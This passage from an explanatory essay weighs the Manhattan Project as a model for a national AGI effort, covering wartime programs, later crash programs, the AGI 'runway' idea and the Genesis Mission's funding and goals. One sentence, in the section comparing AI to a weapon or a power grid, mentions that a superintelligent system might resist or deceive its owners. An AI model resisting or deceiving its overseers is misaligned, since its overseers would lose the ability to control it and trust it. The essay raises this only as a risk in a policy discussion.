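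A Japanese Navy committee that included Nishina concluded by March 1943 that Japan would need ten years to build a bomb. It also thought that neither Germany nor the United States could finish one during the war. People who knew the physics thus did not expect the American success, which suggests that the problem was not simply easy.

The Soviet Union provides two comparisons, one before Hiroshima and one after. During the war it had excellent information but little urgency. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, learned about the American work from spies but could not tell his colleagues, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars as his own. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing the historian David Holloway's research, reports that Soviet leaders saw no need to hurry even when the Americans were about to test a bomb.

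Stalin changed his mind after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee under Beria and made the bomb a top industrial priority, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*. The Soviet test came four years and nine days later. The Americans had taken three years and one month from the start of Army control to Trinity. The Soviet test surprised American intelligence. Its projections had become "more precise but less accurate", according to a CIA study, and it had settled on 1953 as the most likely date.

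The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, and its bomb program had a very different kind of leader, but the program took only about a year longer. Copying made the job easier. The Nuclear Museum cites research suggesting that spying saved six months to two years, so without spying the Soviet program would have taken roughly four and a half to six years.

These cases suggest that a bomb required a large economy, capable physicists and a government willing to commit both. They are weaker evidence that it required Groves's organization. That organization may have saved a year or two, which mattered a great deal in 1945, but the five countries differed in too many other ways for a comparison to give a reliable figure.

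### Fast compared with what?

The Manhattan Project was faster than its rivals but behind its own early schedule. The first plans called for six bombs by July 1944, when there were none. Groves's later forecast was accurate, but he made it with only a year to go. If Japan had surrendered in the spring of 1945, the bomb would have come too late for the war, and politicians might now cite the project as an example of waste.

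That is a problem for anyone who uses the project as evidence. People remember it because it succeeded, and then cite it to show that such projects succeed. Suppose that governments have tried ten crash programs, and that each had only a 20 percent chance of working. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

If each program had a 60 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be over 99.9 percent. We would therefore be almost as likely to see one famous success if crash programs usually failed as if they usually succeeded. A fair test would also need a list of the failures.

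### What suited the method

The bomb met several conditions that made money and urgency unusually effective. AI meets some of them:

| Condition | The bomb in 1942 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published science | Journals had carried the physics of fission until 1940 | Basic training methods are public, but the newest are company secrets |
| A physical end product | A bomb that explodes | Software, with no agreed test of success |
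| One customer | The US government | More than a billion users |
| War powers | Priority ratings, seizure of land, press censorship | The Defense Production Act and export controls |
| Cost no object | A "blank check" from a few congressional leaders | Enormous private spending that has to earn a return |

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina put most weight on the science. They argue that by 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and had to do very little new physics itself. That goes a bit too far, since nobody yet knew the critical mass within a factor of ten, and the project had not yet run into the problems of plutonium-240 and xenon poisoning. But those surprises fit within a theory that physicists trusted. Researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so Martin and Halina considered a crash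 program in AI a much riskier investment.

Martin and Halina's warning about theory has held up less well than they might have expected. AI companies have since made very large gains by spending more on training, without agreeing on what intelligence is. Martin and Halina also wrote that no AI program came near the bomb's funding, a claim that is now badly out of date. Their claim that concern about AI did not match the fear of Hitler is at least debatable, since some of the people building AI say they fear it could cause human extinction.

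Another condition is political. In *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) praise Groves's flexibility and think managers should recover some of his techniques. But they concede that some successes of the 1940s and 1950s may be impossible to repeat with the same methods, because huge projects then served "national priorities" and had fewer stakeholders to satisfy.

The many people with a stake in the Manhattan Project, including the thousand families at Oak Ridge and the taxpayers who did not know they were paying for it, had hardly any way to stop it. A government that tried to merge the AI companies would have to deal with shareholders, cloud customers, state governments and people who live near proposed data centers, most of whom have lawyers who could challenge the merger. Emergency powers could override some of their objections, but the government would have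 to persuade the courts and the public that the emergency was real.

### Later "Manhattan Projects"

Energy is the most thoroughly studied case. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research since the oil crisis of 1973. All figures are in 2008 dollars:

| Program | Total cost | Fiscal years | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | Build an atomic bomb |
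| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | Land people on the moon and bring them back |
| Energy research | $118 billion | 35 | Clean, affordable and reliable energy |

Energy research received almost as much money as the other two programs combined, but the money came more slowly and its aims conflicted. The cheapest fuel may be dirty, and a secure domestic supply may be expensive. The danger it addressed was mainly economic, so support faded when prices fell. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to back large plants that private companies considered too risky. The program ended in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had declined to support it.

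In January 2009 a member of the House introduced a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". It had seven technical goals, including cheaper biofuel, efficient buildings, a way to make nuclear waste harmless, and a working fusion reactor. That June the House rejected it, 256 to 172, as an amendment to another bill. Congress never tried the plan, so it can't count as a failed crash program, but it does show that people can apply the name to a list of projects with little in common.

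Energy research depends on many people and companies adopting new technology, but the bomb and the moon landing did not, according to a 2010 paper in *Research Policy* described in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*

In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the ones that had split the atom and reached the moon. The research produced valuable treatments but did not defeat cancer, which is many diseases. No single discovery could have cured them all.

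Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, did much better. President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project when he announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. The government backed several kinds of vaccine and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, much as Groves built plants before the research was done. Conditions were nearly ideal because scientists had studied the relevant vaccine technologies for years, a trial could show whether a vaccine worked, and the government promised to buy the doses. The program was less successful at getting people to take the vaccines.

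Warp Speed is good evidence that the method can work outside wartime and physics. Together with the efforts on cancer and energy, it also suggests that the method works best on a problem with a clear test of success and a buyer ready for the product.

### Is AGI only a surge of resources away?

A crash program can also fail by starting too early. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell when AGI is within reach of a Manhattan Project. They call this stage the "runway", when the main theoretical discoveries are over and the remaining problems are clear enough for a large engineering effort to solve within several years.

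This explanation relies on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have listed the tasks. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into enrichment, reactors, metallurgy and bomb design, so adding money and people could speed up progress.

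Levin and Maas considered three possibilities for AI. The field might be approaching the runway, or it might already be there because scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. There might also be no runway, if AGI depended on a single idea that would cost almost nothing to apply once somebody had it. In 2020 they thought the first was most likely, largely because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it.

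They proposed six signs to watch, which look rather different in 2026:

- Researchers can list the problems that stand between them and AGI. They can name several, such as carrying out open-ended research, but nobody can show that the list is complete.
- There is a known relationship between resources and results. Companies can predict fairly well how a model's training error falls as computing power grows. They cannot say how much computing power AGI requires.
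- Progress depends heavily on things money can buy. It clearly does, as the spending on chips and data centers shows.
- There are several ways around each obstacle. Competing companies provide some variety, though they share the same basic method.
- Experiments give quick answers. Software tests can take minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing.
- Companies and governments act as if AGI is close. This has changed most. Private spending on AI has soared, and the US government has begun to intervene in the release of individual models.

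By these standards, the paper's main reason for thinking that AI had not reached the runway no longer holds. AI agents now do some of the research, so part of the remaining work is something a company can buy more of. The case that AI is on the runway is now fairly strong but not conclusive.

This makes a government surge less useful, because private investors have already supplied one. Levin and Maas had in mind a program with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, at a cost only a rich state could bear. In 2020 that meant around $80 billion a year. Amazon alone now plans to spend $220 billion, though not all of it on AI. Ten times that would be $2.2 trillion, or about 7 percent of American GDP, and a hundred times would be more than two-thirds of GDP.

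Spending is also an imperfect sign that AGI is near. Much of the money pays for serving existing customers, and both investors and governments can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something close to what people now call AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed a sprint could reach it. They argue that even if nine of ten such sprints are premature, the tenth still matters. That is a good reason for other countries to watch for a sprint, but it does little to justify paying for any particular one.

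### An AI project would have no Trinity test

The Trinity test showed unambiguously that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina doubt that an AGI project would have such a clear result, because researchers disagree about what counts as general intelligence. They point to animal research, where scientists still argue about which behavior shows sophisticated thinking and which tests can detect it.

Rivals face the same difficulty. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. No comparable test will detect a superintelligence, so governments may recognize one only gradually, and each may misjudge its rivals' progress.

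The director of a national project could therefore declare victory too early, or keep asking for money because the goal had moved. A government that could not tell whether it was ahead would also struggle to decide when it could safely slow down, and Aschenbrenner claimed that being able to slow down safely was one of the main advantages of central control.

A project could avoid part of the problem by choosing a narrower goal, such as a system that could do a specified kind of AI research without help or defend a certain network against the best human attackers. Engineers could test for either, so the lack of a universal definition of intelligence would matter little. But each choice would favor some uses over others, and a system could reach the target while lacking the abilities the government wanted. Congress would have to specify the project's purpose, which the US-China commission's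 request left open.

### A weapon or a power grid?

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It grew piecemeal, at first mostly through private companies, while people argued about what form it should take and who should control it. Governments eventually had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. Its effects were enormous, but no single day in its history was comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

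The Modern War Institute article reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread, and how well a country absorbed them often mattered more than whether it had invented them. If AI follows that pattern, reaching AGI a few months before others would not matter very much, and a secret project might slow the spread that produces most of the benefit.

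Aschenbrenner, by contrast, predicts in *Situational Awareness* that AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet". He accepts that it will have civilian uses but replies that nuclear technology did too. The government controlled the first chain reaction and kept the weapons for itself, and private nuclear power flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks that superintelligence will make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that defense therefore has to come first.

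Nuclear technology also has both military and civilian uses, but the military use came first. Groves had no nuclear power customers to cut off in 1942, but AI already has customers, so a government could not simply postpone its civilian uses until the danger had passed.

His better argument is that electricity spread slowly because people had to rewire factories, train workers and invent appliances, whereas a superintelligence could do much of the equivalent work itself. It could also do that work first for whichever army controlled it. The Modern War Institute article allows for this possibility, including a system that could disable an enemy's command networks. So the disagreement is partly about how much human work would still be needed before an army could use a very capable model. Factories, procurement and training would probably still cause some delay even if the software caused none,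 but a country that could disable an opponent's computers might not have to wait for factories.

The article also mentions that a superintelligent system might resist or deceive its owners, a risk that neither comparison captures. Keeping nuclear weapons safe mostly means controlling the people who have access to them. Neither a power station nor a bomb has aims of its own, so history offers little guidance on this risk.

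### The case for Apollo

Some people who want a large national program would model it on the Apollo program, which was civilian and public, rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, propose this in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

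Their main argument is that a secret military AI project would make the public suspicious of AI. They blame the slow adoption of nuclear power partly on its association with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would win a race that depended on how much each country could build. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, but it can partly compensate with larger numbers of older ones.

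Under their plan, the government would pay for AI education, open offices to help small businesses adopt AI (much as agricultural extension offices advise farmers), and support the use of AI in health care and schools. It would also fund safety research, build a national data system, expand the electricity supply, and use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

Much of this is sensible, but it does not closely resemble Apollo. Apollo had a single goal that anyone with a television could check, and NASA was the only customer for a moon rocket. By the Congressional Research Service's criteria, a program to spread AI through schools, clinics and businesses is closer to the energy research of the 1970s, with several goals and millions of customers. It might still be worth the money, but Apollo's record is not a reason to expect it to succeed. Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet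 Union, so China would not necessarily see a public program as peaceful.

Their best idea is for the government to pay for research on methods that AI companies are neglecting. Private investment strongly favors the designs behind today's products. A public program that funded other designs would supply the technical variety that Conant wanted in 1942, without requiring mergers or secrecy.

### Has China learned the real lesson?

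Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that the bomb grew out of decades of public support for basic science, openness among allies and a country that attracted talented people, rather than a three-year crash program. They say China is now applying those lessons by investing in talent and funding research steadily, while Americans remember only the crash program. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China.

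The history supports much of this, since refugee physicists were important from the first warnings to the design of the bombs. In 1939 nine of the world's 14 working cyclotrons were in the United States, according to Popp and colleagues, and Germany had none apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn. A cyclotron was then the only way to make enough plutonium to study, so the United States had an advantage that Groves could not have created by order in 1942.

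But a strong scientific base was not enough to build the bomb, as Britain found. And the Soviet Union built one without an open society, although it borrowed heavily from more open countries. Long investment probably explains which countries could start, and the wartime program explains why the United States finished first. China could therefore be right to invest patiently and still lose to a rival that moved faster at the end, or it could invest patiently and also move fast at the end.

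## What has the US government built under the Manhattan Project name?

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), creating a national effort he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

### A platform for science

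Most of the order concerns a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. It combines the Energy Department's supercomputers with cloud computing, scientific data the government has collected over decades, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents, and laboratories where robots run experiments. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model trained on earlier measurements could suggest candidates, a supercomputer could simulate the most promising ones, and a robotic laboratory could make and test a few. The results would improve the model's next suggestions.

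The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for the work inside his department. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the mission. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" across the government, mainly by coordinating agencies and issuing guidance.

The order set these deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
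|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February | Identify available computing resources |
| 120 days | 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | 22 July | Review the robotic laboratories |
| 270 days | 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November | Send the president the first annual report |

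Most of what the US government has built under the Manhattan Project name is paperwork. In the 270 days after his appointment, Groves took possession of Oak Ridge, hired DuPont and ordered the first racetrack at Y-12. He started with existing plans, but the Energy Department also started with existing supercomputers and laboratories.

The department published 26 challenges in February, according to ANS's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). They include expanding the power grid, improving particle accelerators and finding new quantum algorithms.

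The department's 17 national laboratories supply computers, instruments and data, and their link to the Manhattan Project goes beyond the name. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, both wartime project sites, are now national laboratories, and contractors still run 16 of the 17 laboratories for the government, much as they ran the wartime plants. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the department had the world's three fastest supercomputers in a November 2025 ranking. AI companies seldom enter their clusters in that ranking, so it doesn't show that the government has more computing power than they do.

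Companies take part through agreements with the department. One common kind lets a laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and knowledge, and divides the rights to any inventions. The department announced agreements with 24 organizations on 18 December 2025, as Power Magazine reported.

### Nearly 300 projects

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research teams, according to MeriTalk's *Genesis Mission*. It received more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said this was about two and a half times its previous record for one call.

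On 22 July the department selected 278 of them, fewer than 6 percent. Universities lead 168 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions.

The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. If all the money comes from the original $293 million, the other 277 projects will get an average of:

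($293 million − $60 million) ÷ 277 ≈ $840,000

That would pay for a small team for a year or two. The July selections also only started negotiations, and the department could still cancel any selection. It chose more projects in October and put the first-year total at 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

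The sums across the whole government are larger. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies on the day of the July selections. The agencies that joined then include the Defense Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A consortium of outside organizations grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.

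Even if the agencies spent the $5 billion in one year, that would be only about 4 percent of the $128 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The four biggest technology companies together spend $5 billion on capital projects in about two and a half days.

### What Congress will pay for

For the 2027 budget year, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the mission. Both chambers refused the request. The House Appropriations Committee says its energy bill furthers Trump's order, but the committee also wanted more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for related work in three of the department's offices. Congress has not passed a final bill, and the stopgap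 law that now funds the work expires on 11 December.

Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". He also wants Congress to write the mission into law. This makes sense because he calls it a "decade-long endeavor", and any later president could revoke an executive order. Groves's project had no law of its own either, but it only had to last until the end of the war.

Sources disagree on whether the money for AI would come from other research. The House Science Committee describes the $1.2 billion as a reallocation from the department's Office of Science, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) lists the source as unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil denies reports that his office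 is diverting research funds to the mission.

But on the day he announced the $5 billion, Kratsios also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If AI gets a larger share of a smaller total, other research gets less, whichever account the money comes from. Congress may prevent this, since the House bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, more than it has now.

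Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, supports the mission but warned that earlier cuts, canceled grants and the firing of scientists would harm it, according to the American Institute of Physics. Her objection is strong because scientific AI models are trained on experimental data. The administration wanted to cut biological and environmental research by 54 percent, which would leave AI with less new data in those fields. Gil says that preparing the government's existing data will still take "a huge amount of effort".

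Unlike the wartime project, the mission has to justify its budget in public. But there does not appear to be a public audit of it yet, and the order requires an annual report to the president, not to Congress.

### AI under a new name

In October 2026 the White House opened a website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, where it says that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win. It calls the Genesis Mission the flagship program for science. The other initiatives include AI lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition. The site also promotes exports of American technology and faster permits for data centers.

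On this site, "Super Intelligence" is mostly a new name for AI in general. Trump's 2025 order uses only "AI", but the Department of Energy now describes the same mission as harnessing "Super Intelligence (SI)". The programs listed under this slogan would not build a superintelligence, though someone who saw only the slogan might think the government had begun the project Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted.

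### The mission beside the wartime project

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One general in charge of the work | Wright and Gil in one department, Kratsios coordinating about 15 agencies |
| Money | About $2 billion, hidden from most of Congress | More than $5 billion in commitments, under open budget rules |
| Parallel methods and sites | Several ways to make fissile material | Nearly 300 projects on many different problems |
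| Contractors | The government paid them and owned the plants and product | Companies lend computing and models, with ownership left to later policies |
| Scientific leadership | Oppenheimer led one laboratory toward one weapon | Gil oversees the mission, and hundreds of people lead separate teams |
| Secrecy | Secret from the public | A public program with restricted access to sensitive data |
| Ability to stop | Leaders dropped failing methods but had no procedure for stopping the whole | A yearly review of the challenges, but no procedure for halting a dangerous model |

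The Genesis teams are not all trying to produce the same thing, so having many projects does not make the mission the kind of parallel approach James Conant wanted in 1942. If one team fails to improve the power grid, a successful team in particle physics cannot take its place. Several teams may attempt the same challenge, but the mission as a whole looks more like a large program of research grants than a crash program to build one thing.

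The mission also does not put frontier models under government control. The order provides for the department to train "domain-specific foundation models", large models for particular fields of science. No company has to hand over its model weights, merge with a competitor or let an official choose its next training run. The government's power over the release of frontier models in 2026 came from export controls and a separate access framework.

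The mission could still make a national AGI project easier to start, because it would leave the government with standard contracts, vetted staff and secure computing sites. The project would still need the companies' unpublished methods and far more computing power. It would also need someone with authority over the companies, which this order gives to neither Gil nor Kratsios.

### Does it deserve the name?

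Supporters mostly defend the comparison by pointing to the urgency of the work. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime laboratory in Chicago, cites global competition and rapid advances in AI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that administration officials went further at the launch and compared the mission's scale to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The budget so far is much too small to support that comparison.

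The competition may well be urgent, but the United States has not declared war over it, and the order does not use emergency powers. It gives the department no power to take land and no priority over other buyers of chips, whereas Groves could give a supplier's order the highest priority rating in the country. Seven of its provisions depend on funding from Congress, so Gil has to wait for a budget like the head of any other civilian program.

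The commercial terms are also uncertain. Before DuPont built Hanford, it agreed that the government would own the plutonium and the patents. Trump's order instead requires the energy secretary to write "clear policies" on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, but sets no deadline. The policies must also cover discoveries from experiments directed by AI, which could be especially difficult because American patent law requires a human inventor. It made sense not to impose one rule on hundreds of different projects, but a company would want to know the terms before deciding what to share.

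Critics can also object that the mission depends on companies for advanced models. This is partly borne out by the order, which directs the department to look for computing resources "available through industry partners", and the teams chosen in July will use models those partners supply. A company could raise its price or withdraw a model when an agreement ends. The department's own supercomputers and the specialized models it plans to train give it some protection. In May it also added Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, which a laboratory can keep on its own machines. The wartime government also depended on a company, DuPont, but the government owned the reactors.

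The mission's goal is much vaguer than building a bomb. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The order does not include that target, and there is no agreed way to measure it. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, advises the department to choose challenges with measurable results and be selective about what it builds. The institute thinks Congress should insist on concrete goals and then support the mission. A nuclear plant that opens years earlier would be fairly convincing evidence of success, but a rise in the number of scientific papers would not, because AI can also write papers that nobody needs.
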